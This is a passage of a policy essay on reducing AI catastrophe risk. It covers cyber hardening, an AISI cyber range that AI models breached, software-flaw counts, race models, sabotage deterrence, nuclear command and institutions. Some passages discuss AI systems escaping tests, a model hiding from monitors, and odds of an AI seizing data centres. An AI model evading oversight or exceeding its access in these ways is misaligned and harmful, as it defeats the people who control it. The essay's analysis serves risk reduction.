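Suppose a country needs 24 months to secure its power companies and the dangerous capability spreads in 18. The country is exposed for six months, and a three-month delay in the spread would halve that. If the capability spreads in six months instead, the country is exposed for 18, and the same delay would cut its exposure by a sixth. Someone who steals a frontier model's weights gets the capability at once, leaving defenders no time to prepare.

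Defenders could also use frontier models against attackers who have only weaker ones. Toner thinks this will work to some extent in some cases. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cautions that in biology, even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed by a weaker model. Software is easier to defend because a patch can remove the vulnerability altogether.

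Toner says her argument does not cover AI takeover. A hostile frontier model has its new abilities before anyone else does, so defenders have only the time between recognising those abilities and the model's first serious attempt to use them.

Events in Britain in late 2026 suggest that the time for basic repairs is already short. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were combining widely available hacking software with cheap, capable open models or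 illegally resold access to other models. The agency said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The attacks are therefore good evidence that cheap AI makes it more dangerous to leave known problems unrepaired, though poor evidence that criminals have gained frontier abilities. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* predicts AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years.

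### A hardened network with nobody guarding it

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. On 1 December, the institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest test so far.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by the NCSC. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no deliberate weak path for models to find. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6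 Sol failed every time. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to hold for much longer (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that helped the models. The institute had switched off the models' own safeguards. The network ran automated protection software, but no security team watched it, and neither people nor AI responded to the intrusion. One set of Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, a better starting position than the institute had intended.

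Other test conditions make it hard to tell whether the models would do better or worse against real companies. The network was small and used no cloud services, which is unusual today. It also had no real users or forgotten old machines, both of which often make an attacker's work easier. The institute did not test how much better the models would do with a bigger budget or an expert guiding them.

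The lack of defenders is probably the most important gap. In an exercise that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported in August 2026, its testers got into both a water facility and a government organisation. The water facility quickly noticed the intruders and cut them off, while the government organisation failed to act on its alerts (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails*). The exercise covered only two organisations and did not test them against the Astra models, but it shows that getting in is only part of a successful attack.

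An alert defender has a better chance of stopping an attack that takes longer. GPT-6 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was 42.6 hours, and GPT-6.2 Astra's was 15.4. If, for illustration, a security team had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the intruder in each hour, an attack that took 42.6 hours would finish unnoticed about 11% of the time, and one that took 15.4 hours about 45% of the time. If further hardening doubled the faster model's time, its chance of finishing unnoticed would fall to about 21%. Hardening and monitoring therefore strengthen each other. This calculation may overstate the defenders' chances, since a model that knew people were watching might try to hide.

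Cost is a much weaker barrier. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168. A tenfold increase would bring that to $1,680, which a criminal gang could easily afford.

### What the counts of flaws measure

The wider evidence from 2026 consists mostly of counts of reported software flaws. A publicly reported flaw usually gets an entry, called a CVE, in a shared international catalogue. By 13 November, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) gives a second count of 97,664, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted searching accounts for most of the increase. These counts measure how many flaws were discovered, and many of the flaws were already in old code, so the doubling does not mean that software became twice as dangerous. Software could become safer if the flaws are repaired.

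VulnCheck also finds that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. Because the total number of flaws has doubled, the number exploited has doubled too, from 670 to roughly 1,400. Other counts show smaller increases. According to Hinton, published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws rose only 37%. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. That is an annual pace about two-thirds higher. These totals differ because the organisations use different lists and periods. They also omit undetected exploitation, and a flaw that criminals use once counts the same as one they use against a thousand hospitals.

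Microsoft's October release patched 1,415 flaws, only one of which attackers had already exploited. Before June, the company averaged about 100 a month. These patches protect only the customers who install them. A published patch can also reveal the flaw to attackers, and Google's researchers found that hackers are getting better at using AI to exploit flaws revealed this way. A record month of patches therefore helps organisations that update quickly but may put slower ones at greater risk.

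Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to give security researchers its strongest models, shows the largest gap between finding and fixing flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the project had 37,966 findings by 2 November. Anthropic's public ledger listed 4,866 flaws as reported to the software's maintainers and 217 as fixed. Anthropic (2026) reports more fixes on its dashboard, with 629 of 5,087 disclosed flaws patched. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the dashboard counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report.

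Going by the two figures, about 4% or 12% of reported flaws have been repaired. Both shares are far below 50%, the level below which better searching helps only attackers in the simple model. But both are snapshots, and maintainers have had little time to deal with the more than 4,600 findings Anthropic had added to the ledger since early September. The ledger also omits flaws that large partners such as Microsoft find and quietly repair in their own products. And some findings need no repair. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 did not describe security flaws.

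VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that duplicates in the ledger rose from two to 1,670 in two months. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people find the same flaws while reports wait. If so, attackers may find them too. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has a commercial interest in the comparison, but Anthropic agrees that repair is slow. By October, Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by hand, which its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes to limited human capacity.

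AI may eventually repair a larger share of software flaws. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models to repair six serious flaws and found a low rate of complete repairs. The models often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, and sometimes changed how the program behaved. The flaws were unusually complex and newer models have since appeared, so the rate of complete repairs could rise quickly.

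None of these counts measures the probability of catastrophe. A flaw in a photo editor counts as much as a flaw in a power grid's controls. A catastrophe would depend on a few flaws in the most important systems, a person or AI wanting to cause it, defenders failing to stop the attack, and the damage spreading. The number of exploited flaws could fall by half while all of these became more likely.

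### Attackers at different levels

Hardening probably helps most against attackers who rely on common security mistakes. These include most of the AI-assisted criminals the NCSC describes and, it seems, some AI systems acting outside the limits of a test. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, and Martin reports that in most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. An AI that tried to escape before it was very capable might fail against a network with basic protections.

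Today's best models need harder tests. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI for dangerous abilities, tested the model on real software and hardware. It solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved only 14% to 17% in the first three categories. So some targets still resist a model that can beat a well-built company network that nobody is monitoring. It is unclear how long they will, since the institute's tests went from a weak network to a hardened one in eight months.

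Hardening would probably only delay a superintelligence. It might find flaws that no human or weaker AI could, or persuade an employee to let it in. It might even have written the security software, a worry Kokotajlo and Demski raised in the dispute over *AI 2027*. A three-day delay could still matter if people noticed the attack and could disconnect the machines the AI needed.

The choice of target matters as much as the attacker's skill. An AI that needs computing hardware may be able to use anyone's. If it has a 10% chance of seizing each of 50 suitable data centres, and the attempts are independent, it has a 99.5% chance of getting at least one. Cutting its chance at each data centre to 5% lowers this only to 92%, and even cutting it to 1% leaves it at 39%. But an attacker who wants the weights of the world's strongest model, or control of a particular weapon, has very few possible targets.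 Securing those targets costs far less than securing every computer in the world, and can succeed even if networks elsewhere are weak.

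## Nuclear stability and peace between great powers

A government can guard its AI laboratories well and still rush the work inside them because it fears a rival. Rivalry between great powers, meaning states with global interests and the military strength to defend them, could make an AI catastrophe more likely in three ways:

- Fear of losing a race may lead governments and companies to build and deploy AI with less care.
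- War, or the fear of it, may block agreements on AI that would benefit both sides.
- Nuclear arsenals are a means of mass destruction that an AI system could help set off, whether by hacking, by giving bad advice or by making a decision that people had left to it.

Hostile powers without nuclear weapons would still feel pressure to rush AI development and struggle to reach agreements. A nuclear policy can therefore achieve its goals without changing most of the risk from AI.

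### What guaranteed peace might be worth

Ord guessed that ruling out war between great powers for a century would remove about a tenth of total existential risk. He estimates the total at one in six, so this would be a reduction of about 1.7 percentage points. He explained to Wiblin and colleagues that countries at peace would cooperate better against other dangers and build fewer weapons. The guess covers all existential risks, and Ord did not say how much of the reduction would come from lower AI risk. If peace also cut AI risk by a tenth, his 10% estimate for AI would fall by one percentage point.

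In a 2022 model published under the name poppinfresh, Stephen Clare puts the chance of a serious direct war between great powers by 2100 at about 35%, and the chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War at about 10%. He estimates a 1–2% chance of an existential disaster through great-power war, and attributes more than 99% of that risk to future weapons, which might include military AI. Nuclear war adds little because several unlikely things would have to happen in turn. For instance, Clare suggests that a large nuclear exchange would have only about a 5% chance of causing a severe nuclear winter.

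His estimates for future weapons depend on whether a war happens:

| Step | Without a great-power war | With a great-power war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone develops the weapons | over 50% | over 50% |
| Someone then deploys them | 5–30% | 30–70% |
| Deployment causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

Taking 50% for the first step and the middle of each range for the others gives a risk of about 0.7% without a war and 3.2% with one. Given the 35% chance of war, the total risk is about 1.5%. Guaranteed peace would remove only about 0.9 percentage points, because people might still deploy the weapons in peacetime, by accident or on purpose.

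Clare notes that his result is similar to Ord's, but the agreement is weaker support than it seems because the two estimates cover different things. Ord's rested mainly on the view that peaceful countries cooperate better, while Clare's model omits tension short of war as too uncertain. That is probably its most important omission for AI. Even in a century without a great-power war, tension could lead a government to cut short its safety tests or refuse a treaty, and either could contribute to an AI takeover.

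Several academics whom Clare consulted "kind of hated" the model. They pointed out that it probably lacks feedback loops, such as new weapons worsening relations and so leading to more new weapons. They also objected that it omits important actors, such as rogue states that build weapons of mass destruction. Regional conflicts can draw in the great powers, as the Balkans did before the First World War. Clare accepted that the model misses these dynamics, though he thinks most of the risk comes from direct dealings between the great powers. He expects further research to change some of his estimates by a factor of ten. If feedback is strong, the model understates the value of better relations, because one small improvement would lead to others.

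Stefan Schubert argued in the comments that if future technologies account for most of the risk, peace efforts should focus on the countries most likely to develop them, which may not be the ones with the largest nuclear arsenals. For AI, that suggests focusing on the United States and China. Relations with Russia would matter less than they do for preventing nuclear war.

### A model of the race

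Before the first atomic test, scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of this at three in a million. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that officials in an AI race might accept a 10% or higher chance of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how teams can end up taking such risks even though they would all prefer a safe AI to a disaster. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI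 works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The size of µ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, the teams have similar capabilities, and one that skimps on safety can easily overtake the others.

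The model looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. The calculation is easiest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting an equally careful rival win. But if it would have won anyway, it has now added ε to the chance of a disaster, which costs it ε/*n* on average. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

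*s* × *e* / µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

The risk of disaster is 1 − *s*, or zero if µ is at least *e* × *n*. With two teams, µ = 1 and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the risk is 50%. Halving the enmity raises the safety level to 1 and removes the risk.

That result depends heavily on what the teams know. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to give the risk of disaster in three cases, with µ = 1.

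| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Halving enmity always reduces the risk, but by 50 percentage points in one case and only 11 in others. The benefit also depends on the technology. If µ is 0.2, so that cutting corners on safety helps a team more, halving the enmity between two teams that know nothing lowers the risk only from 90% to 80%.

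More teams usually mean more risk, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, two teams face a 3% risk and five teams about 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

The race in this model is safest when capabilities are unknown, which counts against the hope that openness will calm a race. When everyone knows every team's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To win, the second team would have to choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's level, *s*. This stops being worthwhile when *s* − Δ, the value of winning at that lower level, is no more than *s* × (1 − *e*), the value of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore stay ahead with a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, so the race is most dangerous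 when the lead is small.

This gives some support to an argument for racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that the United States should compete fiercely, partly because it could use some of a healthy lead to improve safety. But measures that widen the lead may also increase enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6. If export controls widened the lead to 0.4 but raised enmity to 0.8, its safety level would fall to 0.5. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would not attack before the United States won, and that the American government would actually use its lead to make AI safe.

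### How far the model can be trusted

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. If advanced AI is fairly safe by default, the percentages in the table are far too high. They also assume that every team knows exactly how much danger each precaution removes. Real developers disagree about this, so the most optimistic may go ahead even if it feels no enmity towards anyone.

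The model also gives every pair of teams the same enmity. In reality, most of the leading developers are companies, and several are American. Peace between the United States and China might reduce government pressure on these companies, but they would still compete with one another for customers.

Later models allow more varied behaviour. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that if two states are only moderately hostile, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that revealing rivals' capabilities can lower the risk as well as raise it, since states that discover a large gap in their capabilities compete less.

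For a government, knowing a rival's capability is different from knowing whether the rival is complying with an agreement. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing firms that would each prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop, provided that the risk of disaster is high relative to profits. When the firms cannot monitor one another perfectly, the result is a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the others will stop first. So inspectors who confirm that a laboratory has shut down a project could make the race safer, while a leak showing that the laboratory is only a month behind could make it more dangerous.

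*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI. Faster progress on safety, greater danger and more patience all favour a slower pace. But a race can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the fastest possible AI development. Two firms that could both gain from slowing down may still race because each expects the other to race. Trust may therefore help, and better relations between governments might help to build it.

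There is little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simple race game. In each round, players chose either a safe move of one step or an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which also paid more immediately. Unsafe moves raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

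Fernández Domingos and Han did not find the effects they had planned to test. People took the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In an unplanned analysis, an opponent's unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe in the next round. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, though this effect was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis.

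These results fit the idea that people cut corners because their rivals do. However, the findings were unplanned, which makes them more likely to be flukes. A setback in the game also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the main reason to think that AI rivals might hold back is that a disaster would hurt both sides.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that governments will voluntarily stop developing dangerous AI, but think threats of sabotage could restrain them. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

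According to this argument, a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has good reason to disable the rival's project. If the rival loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it could dominate every other country. A rival that expects its project to be disabled will not try to build superintelligence alone, since it would pay for a project it could never finish.

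The possible attacks form a ladder:

1. Spies read a developer's messages and find out what to target.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training of an AI or make its chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres and the power plants that supply them.
4. Armed forces strike the data centres.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They believe AI powers are already in this situation, because data centres are easy to attack. Burying one could make construction take three to five times as long and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars.

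They think states would have to work to keep the standoff stable. Each side has to know what the other would treat as a reason to attack, so that it does not mistake a limited strike for the start of a war. Data centres should be far from cities, and inspections should distinguish ordinary AI services from attempts to build superintelligence. States should also agree not to fortify their data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972 for a similar reason, since a country that felt protected might be more willing to attack.

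This last condition conflicts with the case for cyber defence, because a developer would find it hard to secure its systems against criminals and escaping AIs while leaving them open to foreign saboteurs.

The standoff could also make a crisis more dangerous. Governments can count missiles from satellites, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count and tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. A state that wrongly believed its rival was weeks from superintelligence might attack a project that posed no immediate threat. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps attackers hide sabotage. But deterrence works only if the target knows that someone is able and willing to attack. A government whose training run fails by accident may also blame an innocent rival.

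Rendall and colleagues also doubt that either country would readily go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But they think governments might take the risk if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. If so, the threat is least believable early on, when a small act of sabotage might be enough, and most believable when both governments are already frightened.

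Barnett and Scher rate such a standoff as having a high risk of war but only a middling risk of losing control of AI. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on which catastrophe matters most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that threats of sabotage cut the chance of losing control from 10% to 6% but add a 3% chance of nuclear war. If that war counts as an AI catastrophe, the total chance of AI catastrophe falls by only about one percentage point. The chance of extinction falls by more if RAND is right that nuclear war is very unlikely to kill everyone.

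### AI in nuclear command

A race could also change how countries control their nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues expect it to speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. A government that feared losing its weapons to a surprise attack might then let a machine order the retaliation. Weaker states that are losing ground may find this especially attractive, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions. Several countries have given assurances that they won't automate these decisions, but Rendall and colleagues are unsure that every nuclear power would show the same restraint.

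Requiring a human decision removes only some of the danger. Leaders may trust an AI system's advice too much, even though an enemy could have manipulated the system or it might miss something obvious to a person. People are not always cautious, either. Wiblin and colleagues relate a US airman's claim that, during a false alarm in 1962, two men had orders to shoot a lieutenant if he kept refusing to abort his missile launch.

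Advanced AI might also locate a country's submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defence good enough to stop any retaliation. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that these methods could be defeated by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But a government that believed its weapons were vulnerable might fire them early in a crisis, even if it was wrong.

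Nuclear policies differ in how much they affect each of the three links between rivalry and AI catastrophe. The judgements in this table are rough because nobody has measured these effects.

| Policy | Care in developing AI | Agreements on AI | Danger from nuclear arsenals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human control of launches | Little effect | Could be a first, limited agreement | Stops governments handing the decision to AI |
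| Crisis hotlines | Little effect | Could also carry warnings about AI | Help leaders check false alarms |
| Fewer warheads | Little effect | Could build trust and experience of inspections | Limit the damage from a war |
| Weapons that can survive a first strike | May ease the pressure to race | Could make it safer to accept limits | Reduce the pressure to fire early |

Of the things that keep nuclear powers at peace, weapons that can survive a first strike are probably the most likely to affect how carefully countries develop AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states choosing between a race and a moratorium, and includes a variable for the winner's advantage, which depends partly on how quickly winning leads to military superiority. A country that is sure it could still retaliate has less to fear from coming second, so it may be more willing to develop AI slowly. The effect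 would be smaller if a superintelligence could dominate other countries through their economies or computer networks, leaving their nuclear weapons intact but useless.

### The United States and China in late 2026

Hendrycks and colleagues see competition between states as a powerful cause of recklessness. Rendall and colleagues think a race to superintelligence may still be avoidable. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States constructed almost all of the story of such a race. The American government has also been inconsistent, at times loosening its limits on selling advanced chips to China.

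A government may conceal a project from outside researchers. But if China is not yet racing, American efforts to win could start a race. A central objection in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held talks on AI around the time of President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September 2026, even though President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. The White House then announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military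 crisis communications.

The incident channel has a precedent in the direct link that Kennedy and Khrushchev set up because they had found slow communication so dangerous during the Cuban missile crisis. A similar link could help if an AI escaped from a Chinese company and attacked American hospitals, because Beijing could quickly explain that it had not ordered the attack. But the link would not give either country a reason to develop AI more slowly. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also lists sharing methods for testing advanced models among the dialogue's aims. That might do more for safety, provided that developers act on the results.

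Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The United States had tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation that day, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

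Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work. The agreement reduces the danger from their nuclear arsenals if it covers launches and both countries keep to it. But it is hard for outsiders to check whether an officer is making a decision or merely approving a computer's recommendation.

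These steps show that rivals can agree on limited measures while competing hard over chips. None of the reported measures caps AI development. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a treaty without verification would achieve nothing, because each side would fear the other was continuing in secret. Rendall and colleagues warn that even a verifiable agreement might not last, since better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They think joint AI safety research could succeed where other measures fail.

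Better relations therefore reduce this part of the risk only if they lead to agreements that hold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an effective agreement would halve a 20% risk of AI takeover, and that better relations raise the chance of signing one from 20% to 40%. If every signed agreement held, better relations would reduce the risk by two percentage points, from 18% to 16%. If only one in four held, they would reduce it by half a point, from 19.5% to 19%.

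## Institutions and the capacity to respond

An agreement to limit AI holds only if governments can see what developers are doing and make them stop. Both abilities depend on institutions such as regulators, courts, legislatures and the boards of AI companies. Carlsmith distinguishes the difficulty of the AI problem from civilization's competence at handling it, and describes what that competence consists of.

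### Staying within the safety range

Carlsmith starts with a single developer and places its AI systems on one scale of power, which covers both what they can do and what people let them do. The developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built or used so far. Its safety range ends at the most powerful AI it could build and use safely. The developer avoids losing control as long as its frontier stays inside its safety range, and three abilities, which he calls security factors, keep it there:

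- **Safety progress** extends the range. Researchers might learn to control an AI's motives better, or restrict what it could do if it went rogue.
- **Risk evaluation** locates the frontier and the edge of the range, and forecasts where the next project will end up. It includes tests for dangerous abilities.
- **Capability restraint** slows or redirects development when the next step would leave the range. It can come from a company's own caution, an agreement between companies, or a law.

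He compares the developer to an expedition in a dark cave, where patches of slime release poison gas if anyone touches them. Safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a torch for finding it, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear.

Suppose a company's best model is at 60 on an invented scale, its safety range ends at 70, and it plans a model at 80. It could extend the range to 80 first, or not build the model. But if its tests wrongly put the end of the range at 85, even a cautious company would go ahead. Accurate tests would not help if the company ignored them. If it has a 50% chance of recognising that a model is too dangerous and a 50% chance of holding back once it knows, it stops only 25% of the time. Raising one of these chances to 80% increases that to 40%, and raising both to 80% increases it to 64%.

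When there are several developers, one careless developer may be enough to cause a disaster. If each of five developers has an independent 95% chance of staying within its range, the chance that all five do is about 77%. If rules that bind everyone raise each developer's chance to 99%, the combined chance is about 95%. This is a strong argument for public institutions, because a careful developer can't control its rivals' projects.

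Carlsmith adds a catch-all factor, "backdrop capacity", meaning how strong and functional a civilization is overall. It includes wealth, education, the quality of public debate and forecasting, trustworthy government and courts, the ability to settle conflicts, and virtues such as prudence and integrity. He thinks it influences all three security factors in many ways, some indirect, but does not estimate how strongly. He also expects advanced AI to change backdrop capacity, for better or worse.

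### Which reforms could help in time

General government reform would probably improve restraint the most, because restraint often requires writing a rule and enforcing it against a powerful company. Reform could improve risk evaluation if governments hired people who understood AI and gave them access to the models. It would do less for research on controlling an AI's motives, which mostly takes place inside AI companies. But Carlsmith also counts hardening as safety progress, since people can safely use a more capable AI if their networks are secure. Governments can do a lot of that hardening.

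The times in this table are rough judgements.

| Reform | Main effect | Time before it helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside auditors inside AI companies | Risk evaluation | Months |
| Legal power to stop a dangerous project | Restraint | One to several years |
| Security standards for public networks | Safety progress | Several years |
| Less corruption and more public trust | All three, indirectly | A decade or more |
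| Better schools | All three, indirectly | A generation |

The broadest reforms are also the slowest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a broad reform cuts the risk by a fifth but only after ten years, and 70% of the risk falls within those ten years. The reform removes a fifth of the remaining 30%, or 6% of the total. A narrow reform that cuts the risk by only a tenth, but takes effect when 95% of the risk is still ahead, removes 9.5%. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years has little reason to fund better schools as protection against it, though there are many other reasons to fund them.

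### Preparedness scores and Covid-19

Covid-19 tested whether countries that look prepared for a disaster handle it well. The Global Health Security Index scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. It also covers their health systems, compliance with international norms, and "risk environment", which includes government effectiveness, infrastructure and inequality. Early in the pandemic, researchers noticed that countries with higher scores were reporting more cases and deaths.

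Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (The Lancet), compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They used estimates of infections and deaths that correct for under-reporting, and adjusted them for conditions that governments can do little about in the short term, such as altitude, season and the age of the population. Then they tested, one at a time, whether each of 28 other features of a country was associated with its infection rate and with the share of infected people who died.

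The index did not predict either outcome, nor did the World Health Organization's own preparedness evaluations or government effectiveness. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic all scored low on the leading measures but also had low adjusted rates of infection and death.

Countries with more trust and less corruption did have fewer infections. Bollyky and colleagues calculate that infections worldwide might have been 40% lower if every country had trust between people at least as high as Denmark's, and 13% lower if every country had Denmark's level of trust in government or higher. In the richer countries, where vaccines were easier to get, more people got vaccinated where trust was high.

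These figures depend on trust having caused the difference, which the study could not establish. Trust between people tends to be low where inequality and corruption are high, so its link with infection rates may partly reflect their effects. Trust also did not predict how many infected people died, and about 61% of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained.

A year later, BMJ Global Health published a more favourable result for the index. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, looked at excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number that would normally occur. These include Covid-19 deaths that doctors never recorded. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of Covid-19 at the American rate:

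mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (American death rate at each age × number of people of that age)

Adjusting for age matters because rich countries tend to have both higher scores and older populations. Suppose two countries each lose 1,000 people per million, but at American rates the younger country would have lost 500 and the older one 2,000. Their ratios of actual to expected deaths are 2 and 0.5, so the older country did four times as well for its age.

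Across 183 countries, the index had a weak positive correlation with unadjusted excess deaths, at 0.11. After adjustment for age, the correlation was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality, and the index accounted for about 15% of the variation. After allowing for national income, each five extra points on the index were associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower, where the world average ratio was 1.79.

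However, the result depended on whose estimates of excess deaths the study used. Ledesma and colleagues used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. With estimates from the World Health Organization or The Economist, the link disappeared. They note that those alternatives rely more on officially reported deaths, which well-prepared countries may count more completely. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) later supported this explanation. But where records are poor, the institute models deaths partly from other features of a country. If those features also affect the country's preparedness score, the model could produce some of the link by itself. Two of the 2023 study's co-authors, Jessica Bell and Jennifer Nuzzo, also wrote the index's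 2021 edition.

The risk environment was the one part of the index that held up with all three sets of estimates. Government effectiveness alone had a correlation of −0.60 with the mortality ratio, which accounts for about 36% of the variation. This contradicts the Lancet study, even though both used the same institute's data. The outcomes differed because Bollyky and colleagues separated catching the disease from dying of it. They also adjusted for more background conditions.

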